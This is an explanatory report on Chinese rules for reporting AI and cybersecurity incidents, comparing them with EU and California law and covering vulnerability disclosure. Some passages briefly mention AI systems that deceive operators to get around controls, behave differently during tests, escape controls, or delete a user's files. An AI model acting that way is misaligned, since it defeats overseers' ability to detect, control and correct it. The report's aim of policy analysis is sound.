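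California's law on companion chatbots requires operators to report each year, from July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. Xin (2026), *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares the Chinese draft with the laws of California and New York. It concludes that the American laws leave most choices to users and intervene mainly to prevent extremes such as suicide, while the Chinese approach is meant to shape the relationship between person and machine more generally. The Chinese rules therefore regulate more of a companion's design, but the Californian law gives officials a clearer statistic about danger.

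Several other changes in 2025 and 2026 contribute less to incident reporting. The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mentions AI but creates no new binding obligations for AI developers, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the consultancy Concordia AI. In April 2026, ten departments issued trial measures on AI ethics review. Han Kun's *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (2026) describes these measures as turning ethical principles into procedural thresholds. The same article says the CAC was then consulting on draft rules for digital humans (AI-driven virtual characters).

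### TC260's emergency-response guide

The full title of TC260's guide is *网络安全标准实践指南——生成式人工智能服务安全应急响应指南*. China Law & Practice's *Practical Guidelines for Cybersecurity Standards* (2025) translates the second half as "Guidelines for Responding to Security Emergencies in Generative Artificial Intelligence Services". The guide is dated 15 September 2025, and TC260 released it a week later. It is intended for providers and the government departments that respond to incidents.

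According to *China's New AI Safety Guide Targets Emergency Response for Generative AI* (Werner, 2024), the December 2024 draft grouped incidents into content security, data security and network attacks. The final guide instead has ten categories, taken from the general standard for cybersecurity incidents. The examples below apply these categories to the homework chatbot.

| Category | Example |
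|---|---|
| Malicious programs | Ransomware locks the chatbot's servers |
| Cyberattacks | An intruder breaks in through the upload tool |
| Data security | Pupils' conversations leak, or someone poisons the training data |
| Information content | The chatbot produces obscene, false or politically forbidden text |
| Equipment and facility failures | A hardware fault takes the service offline |
| Operating violations | An employee misuses access rights or deletes data by mistake |
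| Hidden security dangers | Engineers find a vulnerability or an unsafe setting |
| Abnormal behaviour | Unusual access or traffic disrupts the service |
| Force majeure | A flood destroys the data centre |
| Other | Anything that fits none of the above |

The categories mix causes with effects, so one event can belong to several. If an intruder alters a company's model so that it praises a terrorist group, the event is a cyberattack, a data security incident and a content incident. The term "hidden security dangers" extends the scheme to problems that have not yet caused harm, which Article 14 does not cover.

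In the general standard, "abnormal behaviour" refers to irregular access and traffic on a network. A model that ignores instructions or deceives its operators would therefore fit most naturally under "other", the category for events that the standard does not name. AI Safety in China notes that the guide does not explicitly address frontier risks, meaning the severe dangers that the most advanced models may pose.

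The guide also has four levels of severity. Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security emergency* lists the draft's names for them as particularly severe (Level 1), severe, moderate and general. Werner suggests that a manipulated model, or harmful output that disrupts public safety, could reach Level 1.

The response has four stages, which Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security* describes in some detail:

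1. Preparation. The company writes plans for different types and levels of incident, sets up a response team, trains staff and holds drills. It also builds a knowledge base of risks, maintains keyword libraries and strengthens its defences.
2. Monitoring and early warning. The company decides what to watch, analyses the data and sets up automatic alerts.
3. Response. The team assesses the incident, starts the relevant plan, investigates, deals with the problem, restores the service and tests it.
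4. Review and improvement. The company evaluates its response, runs simulations and records the lessons.

Under the guide, companies should immediately report incidents in the top three of its four severity levels (Level 3 and above) and report lower-level incidents through routine procedures. The binding rules on cybersecurity incidents also require immediate reporting for the top three of four levels. The guide adds a severity scale and specifies which reports are urgent, both of which Article 14 lacks. But each company grades its own incidents, and two of the criteria, business losses and harm to society, may be hard to judge in the first hour.

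Some researchers see the guide as part of a larger change. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes a growing consensus that China should prepare for AI emergencies and notes that the country now classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters. The guide's procedures support this view, since a company could use the same team and four stages to respond to a model that escaped its controls. But the company would have no specific instructions for recognising or grading such an event.

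The approach may also spread abroad. In August 2026, MIIT, the phone maker Vivo and other Chinese contributors joined a South Korean university in submitting a revised draft of *2nd Revised baseline text for X.sim-genAI Guidelines for security incident management* (2026) to ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. Like TC260's guide, the draft covers how to manage security incidents in generative AI services.

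### What the public reports

Users can report problems that a provider misses or chooses not to report. Article 15 of the generative AI measures requires each provider to set up an easy way to complain, publish its procedure and response times, handle complaints promptly and tell people the outcome. TC260's 2024 requirements for generative AI services suggested telephone, e-mail, text messages and chat windows as possible channels. Article 18 also lets users complain directly to the authorities, for example through the CAC's hotline or its AI complaints section.

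A parent who sees obscene text in the homework chatbot can therefore complain to the company or to the authorities. Complaining to the company may get the fault fixed faster, because its engineers can look up the conversation, but the CAC may never hear of it. The company must report the text to the authorities if it concludes that the text was illegal, but the measures do not generally require it to send them its complaint statistics.

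Wei and Heim argue that public reporting can make products safer, especially when the regulator has the power to act. The CAC has that power, but users report only what they can see, such as an insult or a fake video. They are unlikely to notice poisoned training data or a model that behaves differently during tests, and someone who has followed bad medical advice may not realise it was wrong.

### The 2026 campaign against AI misuse

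The largest published figures on AI problems in China come from a CAC enforcement campaign. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported on 2 September that cyberspace authorities had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of illegal or rule-breaking content, acted against more than 49,000 accounts, and dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps. The campaign targeted false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation of real people, and content that infringes minors' rights.

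The totals show that the CAC can get a whole industry to act quickly. Douyin, Weibo, Tencent and other platforms expanded their databases of manipulated faces, cloned voices and known violations. Chatbot companies tightened their review of training data and output, and phone makers rechecked apps already in their app stores. The databases could be more useful than the totals for studying AI misuse, because they contain actual examples.

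The totals do not show how many incidents occurred. If thousands of accounts repost one fake video, the authorities may count thousands of removals for a single act of deception. The totals also do not distinguish faults in a model from deliberate misuse of a working one. Most of the campaign's targets are forms of misuse, such as swapping a celebrity's face into an advertisement. But the published examples also include AI agents that generated dialogue that was sexually explicit or harmful to minors, and in those cases the product itself may have been at fault.

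The totals also leave out the number of people harmed, the models involved, and whether providers, platforms, officials or the public found the content. A rise in next year's total could mean more abuse, better detection software or a longer campaign. The units are also uncertain. September's 2,400 websites and apps are far fewer than the 14,000 AI products in the CAC's July figure, so the two totals must count different things.

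*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes post-incident reviews and investigation reports in its criteria for a country's capacity to respond to AI incidents. The CAC's September examples identify types of offenders and offences, but an engineer trying to prevent the next failure would also need to know what failed in the product and which fix worked.

### How the EU and California differ

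Wei and Heim counted only four jurisdictions with reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI in November 2025: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. Serious harm or danger triggers the duty to report in the EU and California, whereas in China the trigger is illegality. The table compares China's Article 14 with Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, part of a set of rules the EU is introducing in stages, and California's SB 53, in force since January 2026.

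| | China, Article 14 | EU, Article 73 | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of public generative AI services | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Developers of frontier models |
| What triggers a report | Illegal output or illegal use | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights | Catastrophic harm; injury or death from stolen model weights or loss of control; certain deception by a model that increases catastrophic risk |
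| Who receives it | "Relevant departments in charge" | National market surveillance authority | Office of Emergency Services |
| Usual deadline | None | 15 days | 15 days |
| Faster deadline | None | 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or widespread violations | 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

Article 14 requires a Chinese provider to correct the problem, but not to explain its cause or tell officials whether anyone was hurt. A European provider must investigate the incident, assess the risk and take corrective action. Its duty to report depends on whether its system caused the harm or is reasonably likely to have done so.

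California's law can also require a developer to report a model that deceives it to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The duty can apply before anyone is injured and before the public has access to the model. Article 14 would impose no duty on a Beijing laboratory that discovered the same behaviour in an unreleased model.

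The Western laws also have large gaps. Most general chatbots are not high-risk systems under the EU's Act, although a separate article requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. SB 53 reserves "catastrophic" for risks such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than US$1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A chatbot that encouraged one teenager's suicide would normally fall below that threshold. In China, the company could have to report the same conversation if it judged the chatbot's words to be illegal content, even if the teenager came to no harm.

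## The 2025 rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents

The Incident Reporting Measures have most of what Article 14 of the generative AI measures lacks: deadlines, a form, a severity scale and named recipients. The CAC issued the Measures on 11 September 2025 and released the text on 15 September, according to Clifford Chance's *China released the Administrative Measures on the Reporting of Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025). They took effect on 1 November and have 14 articles and an annex on severity. In its questions and answers, the CAC said the Measures were meant to limit losses from incidents, fill in the details of the Cybersecurity Law, and follow international practice, citing the United States, the European Union, Australia and India.

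### Deciding whether there is an incident

An operator that discovers a problem must first decide whether it is a cybersecurity incident. Article 12 covers almost any cause, so the decision depends on whether the event has harmed a network or information system, or its data or business applications, and whether it has had a negative effect on the state, society or the economy.

If an engineer at the Hangzhou company deletes the homework chatbot's database by mistake, the answer to the first question is clearly yes, even though nobody attacked anything. The answer to the second depends on how many people relied on the data and how quickly the company restores it.

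### The four levels

The operator next grades the incident as ordinary, relatively large, major or particularly major. The annex sets numerical thresholds for the top three levels, and meeting any one of a level's thresholds is normally enough to put the incident at that level. The figures below come from AnJie Broad's *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2025), with Mayer Brown's conversions into dollars. A prefecture is an administrative area between a province and a county, usually a city and its surroundings.

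| Type of harm | Relatively large | Major | Particularly major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure stops completely | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| Main functions of critical infrastructure stop | 30 minutes | 3 hours | 24 hours |
| Important government, institutional or news websites go offline | 2 hours | 6 hours | 24 hours |
| Share of the local population affected | 30% of a prefecture | 50% of a prefecture | 50% of a province |
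| People whose utilities or transport suffer | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
| People whose personal information leaks | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
| Direct economic loss | 5 million yuan (US$700,000) | 20 million yuan (US$2.8 million) | 100 million yuan (US$14 million) |

The thresholds for critical infrastructure are much stricter than those for other services. If a designated payment system stops for 12 minutes, its operator has to report the outage. The annex sets no threshold for how long an ordinary commercial chatbot can be offline, so a day-long outage would have to be reported only if it affected enough people or cost the chatbot's owner more than 5 million yuan.

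Accounts of the annex disagree on one row, the shortest outages of critical infrastructure that must be reported. JETRO's *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026), a guide that a Beijing law firm wrote for Japan's trade promotion agency, gives 30 minutes for a complete stop and two hours for a loss of main functions. Mayer Brown and AnJie Broad both give 10 and 30 minutes. An operator would be safer using the shorter times.

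The annex also sets thresholds for illegal or harmful content that spreads after someone attacks or alters a website. The incident is relatively large if the content stays on a homepage for 30 minutes or on another page for two hours, or if it receives 1,000 reposts or 10,000 views. It is particularly major if the content stays on a homepage for six hours or on another page for 24 hours, or if it receives 100,000 reposts or 1 million views. AnJie Broad mentions only government systems and news sites here, but JETRO includes online platforms, as the 2023 draft did. If JETRO is right, a single popular page on an altered platform could bring a company to the reporting threshold, while a data leak of the same size would fall well below it.

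Some thresholds are not numerical. "Important data" and "core data" are legal categories for information whose loss could harm national security or other major public interests. Core data is the more sensitive category. Mayer Brown says any leak or theft of important data makes an incident at least relatively large, and losing core data makes it at least major. AnJie Broad's version also requires a threat to national security and social stability. Each level also has a general clause covering other threats of similar seriousness, so a company cannot be sure an incident is ordinary just because it falls below every numerical threshold.

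The operator grades its own incident, often before it knows how many records have leaked or how much money it will lose. It has a reason to estimate low, because the difference between 990,000 and 1 million leaked records determines whether it has to report at all. The form has a space for the operator to explain its grading, which is a partial check. JETRO's copy includes an instruction to list the annex provisions the operator relied on.

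### Which levels an operator must report

Operators must report relatively large, major and particularly major incidents. In September 2025, AnJie Broad noted that the official reporting website offered only these three levels, but it found no explicit exemption for ordinary incidents and suggested that careful companies might report them anyway. JETRO's later guide interprets Article 4 as limiting the duty to the top three levels, and CBL Translations' English text supports this interpretation. According to JETRO, the form in the CAC's WeChat mini-program also has a box for ordinary incidents, so companies can apparently report them voluntarily.

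An incident too small to report under the Measures may still fall under other rules. Mayer Brown notes that an industry regulator may require reports of incidents below the CAC's thresholds. Article 57 of the Personal Information Protection Law requires a company to notify the authorities and the people affected when personal information has leaked or may have leaked, with no minimum number of victims. The company may skip telling individuals if it has effectively prevented harm. A leak of 900,000 users' details would be ordinary under the Measures, but the company would still have to notify the authorities under Article 57.

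### The link to the national standard

GB/T 20986-2023, the national standard behind the annex, classifies incidents by type, such as cyberattack or equipment failure, and by severity. The CAC's annex covers only severity, and the CAC describes it as a limited list of quantitative indicators. An operator can use the standard's categories to fill in the incident's type.

The standard is a recommendation, but the thresholds are binding because the CAC put them in an annex to a departmental rule. TC260's emergency-response guide draws on the same standard, so a company can describe an event's type in much the same way under the guide and the rule. The grades may still differ, because the grade under the guide also depends on how important the AI service is.

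### Three routes and their deadlines

The recipient and deadline for a report depend on who operates the affected system. Operators should always report as soon as they can, and the times below are the maximum allowed.

| Operator | First recipient | Operator's limit | Onward report of major and particularly major incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | The sector's protection department and the police | 1 hour | Protection department to the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security, within 30 minutes |
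| Central party and state bodies and their directly affiliated units | The cyberspace office of their own department | 2 hours | That office to the CAC, within 1 hour |
| Everyone else | The provincial cyberspace office | 4 hours | Provincial office to the CAC, within 1 hour |

A protection department is the authority responsible for a sector's critical infrastructure, such as the energy or finance regulator. The national CAC should therefore hear of a major incident within 90 minutes if it involves critical infrastructure, three hours if it involves a central body and five hours if it involves any other company. The national CAC then informs other departments about incidents at central bodies. Provincial offices inform other departments at their own level when they report to the national CAC.

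These deadlines are very short by the standards of AI regulation. The shortest deadline in California's SB 53, for example, is 24 hours. PwC's *China's cyber reporting rule pushes limits of response readiness* (2026) calls the requirements "among the world's strictest".

The rules are less clear about when the time starts to run. In CBL Translations' text, the duty begins when an operator becomes aware of an incident. But a note on the reporting form, in both AnJie Broad's and JETRO's translations, counts the four hours from the incident itself. Counting from awareness is more workable, since a company may discover a theft weeks after it happened. But a company that had ignored its own alarms might have trouble persuading officials that it had only just learned of the theft.

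### Who has 30 minutes

According to some accounts, operators must report the most serious incidents within 30 minutes. CADE's *China introduces strict one-hour deadline for reporting major cyber incidents* describes a one-hour limit for all network operators, shortened to 30 minutes for the most critical events. JETRO's guide also lists a 30-minute limit for operators of critical infrastructure.

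The CAC's explanation in Chinese shows that this is a mistake. The subject of the sentence with the half-hour limit is 保护工作部门 ("protection department"), and the limit runs from 收到报告后 ("after receiving the report"). The sentence before it gives the operator one hour, with no shorter limit for more serious incidents. CBL Translations and Mayer Brown also apply the 30 minutes to the receiving authority.

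If a power company detects a particularly major incident at 09:00, it has until 10:00 to tell its protection department and the police. If the department receives the report at 10:00, it has until 10:30 to tell the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security. This 30-minute limit does not apply to the power company.

CADE's one-hour limit for all operators is also wrong for the final Measures, though it was correct for the 2023 draft.

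### What goes into the report

Article 7 lists what an operator has to include:

1. The organisation's name and basic information about the affected systems.
2. The time, place, type and level of the incident, the harm so far, and the measures taken and their effect. After a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment, the operator adds the amount demanded, the method of payment and the date.
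3. How the incident is developing and what further harm it could cause.
4. A preliminary analysis of the cause.
5. Leads for tracing the source, including suspected attackers, their route into the system and the vulnerabilities they may have used.
6. The next steps in the response and any help the operator needs.
7. What the operator has done to preserve the scene.
8. Anything else that officials should know.

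Few companies could answer all of this in four hours. If the cause, effects or likely development are still unclear at the deadline, the operator can send the first two items and add the rest later.

Sources disagree about the deadline for the missing details. CBL Translations gives 24 hours, but Mayer Brown and AnJie Broad both translate the requirement as to report "promptly" or in a timely manner. The official form sets a limit of 72 hours after the first report. CBL's figure matches the 2023 draft, and its translation is loose elsewhere, rendering the preservation of the scene as "environmental protection". The 72-hour limit is therefore the better guide for companies. Important new findings require a further report in any case.

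The operator has 30 days from the end of its response to send a closing report through the same channel. It covers the cause, the emergency measures, the harm, who was responsible, what the operator has corrected and the lessons learned. This is likely to be the most valuable document in the process for preventing similar incidents. But it also requires the company to assign blame in a report to the authorities, which creates the conflict between learning and punishment that Wei and Heim found in other industries. None of the 14 articles provides for publishing these reports or passing their lessons to other companies.

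### The 12387 channels

The 12387 hotline and the CAC's five other channels, which include a WeChat mini-program and a fax number, feed a shared reporting system. Members of the public and organisations that do not run the affected network can also use these channels, and Article 6 encourages them to report the more serious incidents. A security researcher who finds a company's customer records for sale could alert the authorities before the company does.

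For operators of critical infrastructure, a call to 12387 does not replace the reports to their protection department and the police.

### What the form leaves out about AI

Neither the list in Article 7 nor the official form mentions AI. AnJie Broad translated the version of the form on the CAC's reporting website, and JETRO translated the one in the WeChat mini-program. Both versions have fields for the organisation, the affected facility, the course of events, the harm, the response and the cause, but none for an AI model's name, version or filing number. They also have no field for whether an AI system failed, came under attack or helped someone carry out an attack.

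JETRO's version has boxes for nine types of incident. These are the categories in TC260's guide for generative AI, except that "information content" is missing. A company whose chatbot produced dangerous text would have to choose "other", if the event counted as a cybersecurity incident at all.

A company can still mention AI in its own words, most naturally when describing the affected facility or the cause. But to count the incidents that involved AI, the CAC would have to read or search these descriptions, and it would miss any incident where the company didn't mention AI. A space for the model's filing number would let officials connect an incident with the model's safety assessment and the apps that depend on the model. Without one, they have to match records by company and product name.

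The threats the CAC had in mind help explain the form's design. *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules* (Woo and Chen, 2026) discusses the Measures in the context of persistent attacks by "advanced persistent threat" groups, well-resourced hackers who stay inside a network for a long time. The details about attackers, routes and vulnerabilities are useful for tracing such groups, but less useful for finding out why an AI agent deleted a customer's files while following an ordinary instruction.

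The revised Cybersecurity Law includes new language on AI, but it still does not require companies to identify AI in an incident report. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025), a translation with commentary, treats that language as the most notable amendment.

### A leak discovered at 09:00

Suppose the Hangzhou company discovers at 09:00 on Monday 2 November 2026 that 1.2 million users' records have leaked. It does not run critical infrastructure or belong to a central government body, so it has four hours to report to Zhejiang's cyberspace office. A leak affecting between 1 million and 10 million users is graded "relatively large" unless another threshold raises the grade.

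| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Monday 2 November, 09:00 | Staff discover the leak, start the emergency plan and grade the incident. |
| As soon as they suspect a crime | The company tells the police. The Measures set no number of hours for this. |
| Monday, 13:00 | Deadline for the first report to Zhejiang's cyberspace office. |
| Thursday 5 November, 13:00 | Deadline for the missing details, if the company sent its first report at 13:00 on Monday. |
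| Friday 13 November | The company finishes its response. |
| Sunday 13 December | Deadline for the closing report. |

By 13:00 on Monday the company needs to describe the affected system, what happened, how many people the leak affects and what it has done so far. It does not yet need to know how the records got out. If it reports earlier, its 72 hours to provide the remaining details also start earlier.

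Zhejiang's office does not have to alert the national CAC within an hour, because that deadline applies only to major and particularly major incidents. The national CAC could still see the report if the company used one of the shared 12387 channels.

If engineers discover at 15:00 that the leak affects 12 million people, the incident becomes major and the company must send an update promptly. If Zhejiang's office receives the update at 15:20, it must tell the national CAC by 16:20 and inform other provincial departments at the same time.

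Outside the Measures, the company may also have to notify the users themselves, and the guardians of any children among them.

A company that waits until an incident happens to look up the right telephone number could easily miss the reporting deadline. Mayer Brown advises companies to keep an up-to-date inventory of their systems and data, identify their contacts at each regulator and prepare report templates in advance. JETRO recommends holding an emergency drill at least once a year and keeping records to show inspectors.

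### Contractors

Many companies learn of an incident from someone else, such as the firm that runs their servers. Under Article 5, operators must therefore require their contractors, by contract or other means, to tell them promptly about any incident they detect and to help report it. This rule covers contractors that provide cybersecurity, system operation and maintenance services. AnJie Broad's translation adds "other services", which might include a developer that supplies an AI model.

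Article 5 requires the contractor to report incidents promptly to the operator, which remains responsible for telling the authorities. Suppose a cloud company notices at 02:00 that someone is copying the homework chatbot's database, but tells the Hangzhou company only at 09:00. If the deadline runs from when the operator becomes aware, the Hangzhou company has until 13:00, and the authorities may receive the report 11 hours after the contractor noticed the theft. The Measures do not define "promptly", so Mayer Brown recommends that companies put a time limit and audit rights in the contract. A large cloud provider is usually a network operator too, and may have to report separately if the incident harms its own systems.

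### Penalties

The Measures contain no fines of their own. Article 10 refers to existing laws, chiefly the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, made the penalties considerably harsher. Before the amendment, authorities could fine an operator that neglected its basic security and reporting duties only if it refused to correct the problem or had caused harm to cybersecurity. According to JETRO, Article 61 now has three steps:

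- A violation can bring a fine even if the operator corrects it and nobody suffers.
- The fine increases if the operator refuses to correct the violation or harms cybersecurity.
- The heaviest fines apply to serious consequences, such as a large data leak or the loss of some of the functions of critical infrastructure. The ceiling is 10 million yuan (about US$1.4 million) for a company and 1 million yuan for a responsible individual.

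The amendment also lets authorities punish other employees who were directly responsible, not only the manager in charge.

Fines for a leak of personal information can be much higher. In grave cases the Personal Information Protection Law allows up to 50 million yuan (about US$7 million) or 5% of the previous year's revenue, which AnJie Broad reads as whichever is higher. Authorities can also suspend the business, revoke its licence and ban responsible individuals from certain roles.

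Under the Measures, an operator faces a heavier penalty within these ranges if it causes major harm by reporting an incident late, leaving out information, lying about it or concealing it. The Measures also hold government departments and their staff accountable for breaking the reporting rules, which matters because the system relies on several offices to pass reports upwards.

### Leniency for those who report

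Article 11 allows, but does not require, authorities to reduce or waive an operator's liability if the operator took reasonable and necessary protective measures, followed its emergency plan, effectively reduced the harm and reported on time.

This is an improvement on the generative AI measures, but it helps companies that were already well defended the most. A company that left its database open to anyone on the internet will struggle to meet the first condition, so it has the most to lose from an honest report. JETRO notes that many companies in China, including Japanese ones, have not yet adopted the compulsory system that grades networks by importance and sets security requirements for each grade. Those companies may find it hard to show that their protection was reasonable.

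The Cybersecurity Law's new Article 73 also confirms that the general rules on lenient penalties apply, including those for an offender that removes the harm on its own initiative. AnJie Broad nevertheless suspects that the CAC's criteria for setting penalties leave more room to increase a penalty for failing to report than to reduce it.

### What changed from the 2023 draft

The CAC published a draft for comment on 8 December 2023, nearly two years before the final version took effect. Mondaq's *A Deep Dive into the Proposed Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* describes the draft's most demanding feature, a one-hour deadline for reporting every incident in the top three levels. Under that deadline, the Hangzhou company would have had to report its 09:00 leak by 10:00.

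| | 2023 draft | Final Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's deadline | 1 hour | 1, 2 or 4 hours, depending on the operator |
| Recipient for most companies | Local cyberspace office | Provincial cyberspace office |
| Missing details | 24 hours | Promptly; 72 hours on the official form |
| Closing report | 5 working days | 30 days |
| Share of a province's people affected in a particularly major incident | 30% | 50% |

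The CAC thus gave most companies more time at every stage but left several of the highest thresholds unchanged. The draft's annex, *网络安全事件分级指南* (2023), already classed an incident as particularly major if critical infrastructure stopped for six hours, 100 million people's information leaked, or direct losses reached 100 million yuan.

The final rules define an incident more broadly than the draft did. According to Protiviti's *《网络安全事件报告管理办法（征求意见稿）》运营者应对建议* (2024), the draft covered harm to systems or their data that negatively affected society. The final version adds harm to business applications and negative effects on the state and the economy, and it names attacks and vulnerabilities among the causes. Including business applications could matter for AI products, because a company might dispute whether a faulty model had damaged any data but would find it harder to deny that its application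 had stopped working.

The draft's annex counted the loss of state secrets when grading an incident. The final annex refers to core data instead, and Article 13 leaves incidents involving state secrets to separate rules.

### Enforcement since November 2025

In the first 13 months, neither the CAC nor the police appear to have published a penalty under the Measures or the number of reports they have received. Some penalties may have gone unnoticed, either because a local case attracted little attention or because authorities punished a company under one of the three laws without mentioning the Measures. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many companies report on time, how often officials grant leniency or how many of the incidents involve AI.

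The total may be fairly small. JETRO tells Japanese companies that they are unlikely to have an incident that reaches the "relatively large" level, because they hold limited amounts of important data and personal information. The same is probably true of most small AI companies. But a large consumer chatbot can hold personal information on tens of millions of people, so a single leak can reach the top levels.

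Companies that conceal incidents now face a greater risk of discovery. The Ministry of Public Security's rules on inspecting network operators took effect on 1 October 2026. Xinhua reported in August that the rules provide for online patrols and on-site checks of whether operators and data handlers are meeting their legal duties. Police can order corrections, send warning notices or impose penalties. An inspector who finds signs of an old leak in a company's logs can check whether the company reported it.

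## Reporting software flaws, including flaws in AI products

Makers of network products must report vulnerabilities to MIIT even if nobody has exploited them and no fix exists. MIIT passes the reports to the police and CNCERT. Foreign researchers have found evidence that some reported flaws may reach state hackers. Since December 2025, a separate system under MIIT has also collected reports of flaws in AI products.

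### The two-day rule

MIIT, the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security issued the regulations on network product vulnerabilities on 12 July 2021, effective 1 September. The CAC coordinates supervision and MIIT has overall responsibility for it, according to a summary by two lawyers (Duan and Xie, 2021).

A maker's duties begin when it discovers a flaw in its product or someone informs it of one, according to Mok (2021), in *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*. It then has to do four things:

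1. Check the flaw and assess how much harm it could do. If the flaw is in a component from another supplier, the maker must tell that supplier immediately.
2. Report the flaw to MIIT's online platform within two days, which English accounts often call the 48-hour rule.
3. Fix the flaw promptly.
4. Tell users who need to update the product or protect themselves, and help them do so.

According to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, the report gives the product's name, model and version, and describes the flaw's technical characteristics, potential harm and scope.

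If a researcher warns the Hangzhou company on a Monday about the upload-tool flaw that exposes pupils' conversations, the company must tell MIIT by Wednesday, even if its engineers need another week to write a fix. It would have only four hours to report a serious theft of the same conversations.

Makers must also keep a channel open for outsiders to report flaws and save its logs for at least six months, according to HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*. In 2021, a maker that failed to fix or report a flaw could be fined up to 500,000 yuan (about US$70,000), according to the law firm Garrigues.

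The two-day reporting duty applies to makers, and Article 6 only encourages other people to notify the maker. Some early accounts exaggerated who has to report, including Vumetric's *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* (2021), which states that anyone in China who finds a vulnerability must tell the government. In practice the difference is small, because a maker that hears from a researcher must then inform MIIT.

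The regulations also bar researchers from exaggerating a flaw's severity or releasing code that shows how to exploit it. Researchers generally have to wait for a fix before publishing anything about the flaw, and they may not send unpublished details abroad to anyone except the product's maker.

### Three databases

Three national databases hold reports of software flaws, and their names are easy to confuse. Much of what outsiders know about them comes from *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank.

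| Database | Who runs it | Main sources | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Vulnerability Database (NVDB) | MIIT | Compulsory reports from makers | Selected warnings, but no public list of flaws |
| China National Vulnerability Database (CNVD) | CNCERT | MIIT's platform, voluntary reports and partner databases | Flaws, usually once a fix exists |
| China National Vulnerability Database of Information Security (CNNVD) | Ministry of State Security | Security companies and public sources | Flaws that are already public elsewhere |

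MIIT's database had five sections in 2023: general network products, industrial control systems, Chinese-made technology for government, connected vehicles and mobile apps. Only Chinese nationals with a Chinese telephone number could use it, and only between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Beijing time. MIIT also pays people to look for flaws. A project on connected vehicles funded at least 61 research contracts, and a laboratory that probably worked on six of them has published attacks on foreign brands, including Tesla.

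CNCERT's database is meant for defence. It collects reports of flaws from a university database, a commercial marketplace and a forum for security researchers, as well as from MIIT. CNCERT gives early details to selected technology partners so that they can protect their customers.

The Ministry of State Security runs the third database through its 13th Bureau. Security companies can join as "technical support units" if they supply enough flaws. A top-tier company must employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. The number of support units grew from 15 in 2016 to 151 in 2023. Cary and Del Rosso calculated from the entry requirements that these companies send the ministry at least 1,955 flaws a year, including 141 critical ones.

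### How a report can reach an intelligence agency

The 2021 regulations do not name the Ministry of State Security as a recipient of makers' reports. Cary and Del Rosso nevertheless found a route by which it could see them:

1. A maker reports a flaw to MIIT's platform.
2. MIIT shares the report with a police notification centre and with CNCERT, as the regulations require.
3. CNCERT's database gives its technology partners access to flaws.
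4. Those partners include the Beijing office of the ministry's 13th Bureau. They also include Beijing Topsec, a military contractor connected to the hack of the US insurer Anthem, and a centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that researches both attack and defence.

Information can also travel informally through companies that work with more than one database. Of the 103 companies Cary and Del Rosso identified on membership lists for MIIT's database, 48 also contributed to the Ministry of State Security's.

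It is harder to show that hackers have used the reports. Cary and Del Rosso argue that organisations with offensive missions would be negligent to ignore such useful material. They also cite Microsoft, which reported in 2022 that Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days, flaws the maker has not yet had a chance to fix. Microsoft considered the regulations a likely cause, but it had less than a year of data.

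The clearest statistical evidence comes from 2017, when the security company Recorded Future found that the ministry's database was slow to publish some of the most serious flaws, probably because the ministry's hackers were using them. The ministry then removed the historical data from the database's website. The finding is good evidence of how the ministry has treated flaws in its own database, but it came four years before reports to MIIT became compulsory.

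Publication also fell after the regulations took effect. CNCERT published a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems in its database each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. If MIIT had been passing researchers' findings to manufacturers, the flaws should have appeared in the database once the manufacturers released fixes. One foreign company told Cary and Del Rosso that it was reporting flaws in its products to MIIT but receiving no reports of flaws that others had found in them. Slow repairs could explain part of the fall, since factories and power stations cannot easily stop their equipment for an update.

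The Ministry of Public Security, which oversees China's police, may also get software flaws from the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest. In leaked files from the Chinese contractor i-Soon, employees discuss a request to the ministry for zero-days from the contest, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Winnona DeSombre Bernsen of the Atlantic Council called the contest a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry.

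The USCC's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), a report by a commission that advises the US Congress, states more definitely that the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government. However, there appears to be no public case in which a flaw has been traced from a maker's compulsory report to an attack. There is strong evidence that intelligence officers can see at least some of the reports, and it would be surprising if they never used them.

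### China's official position

The government presents the system as defensive. According to The Hacker News' *China Vulnerability Disclosure Program* (2021), the regulations' stated purpose is to prevent security risks by standardising how people find, report, fix and publish flaws. They forbid any organisation or individual to use flaws to endanger network security. China's foreign ministry regularly says the country opposes all forms of cyberattack.

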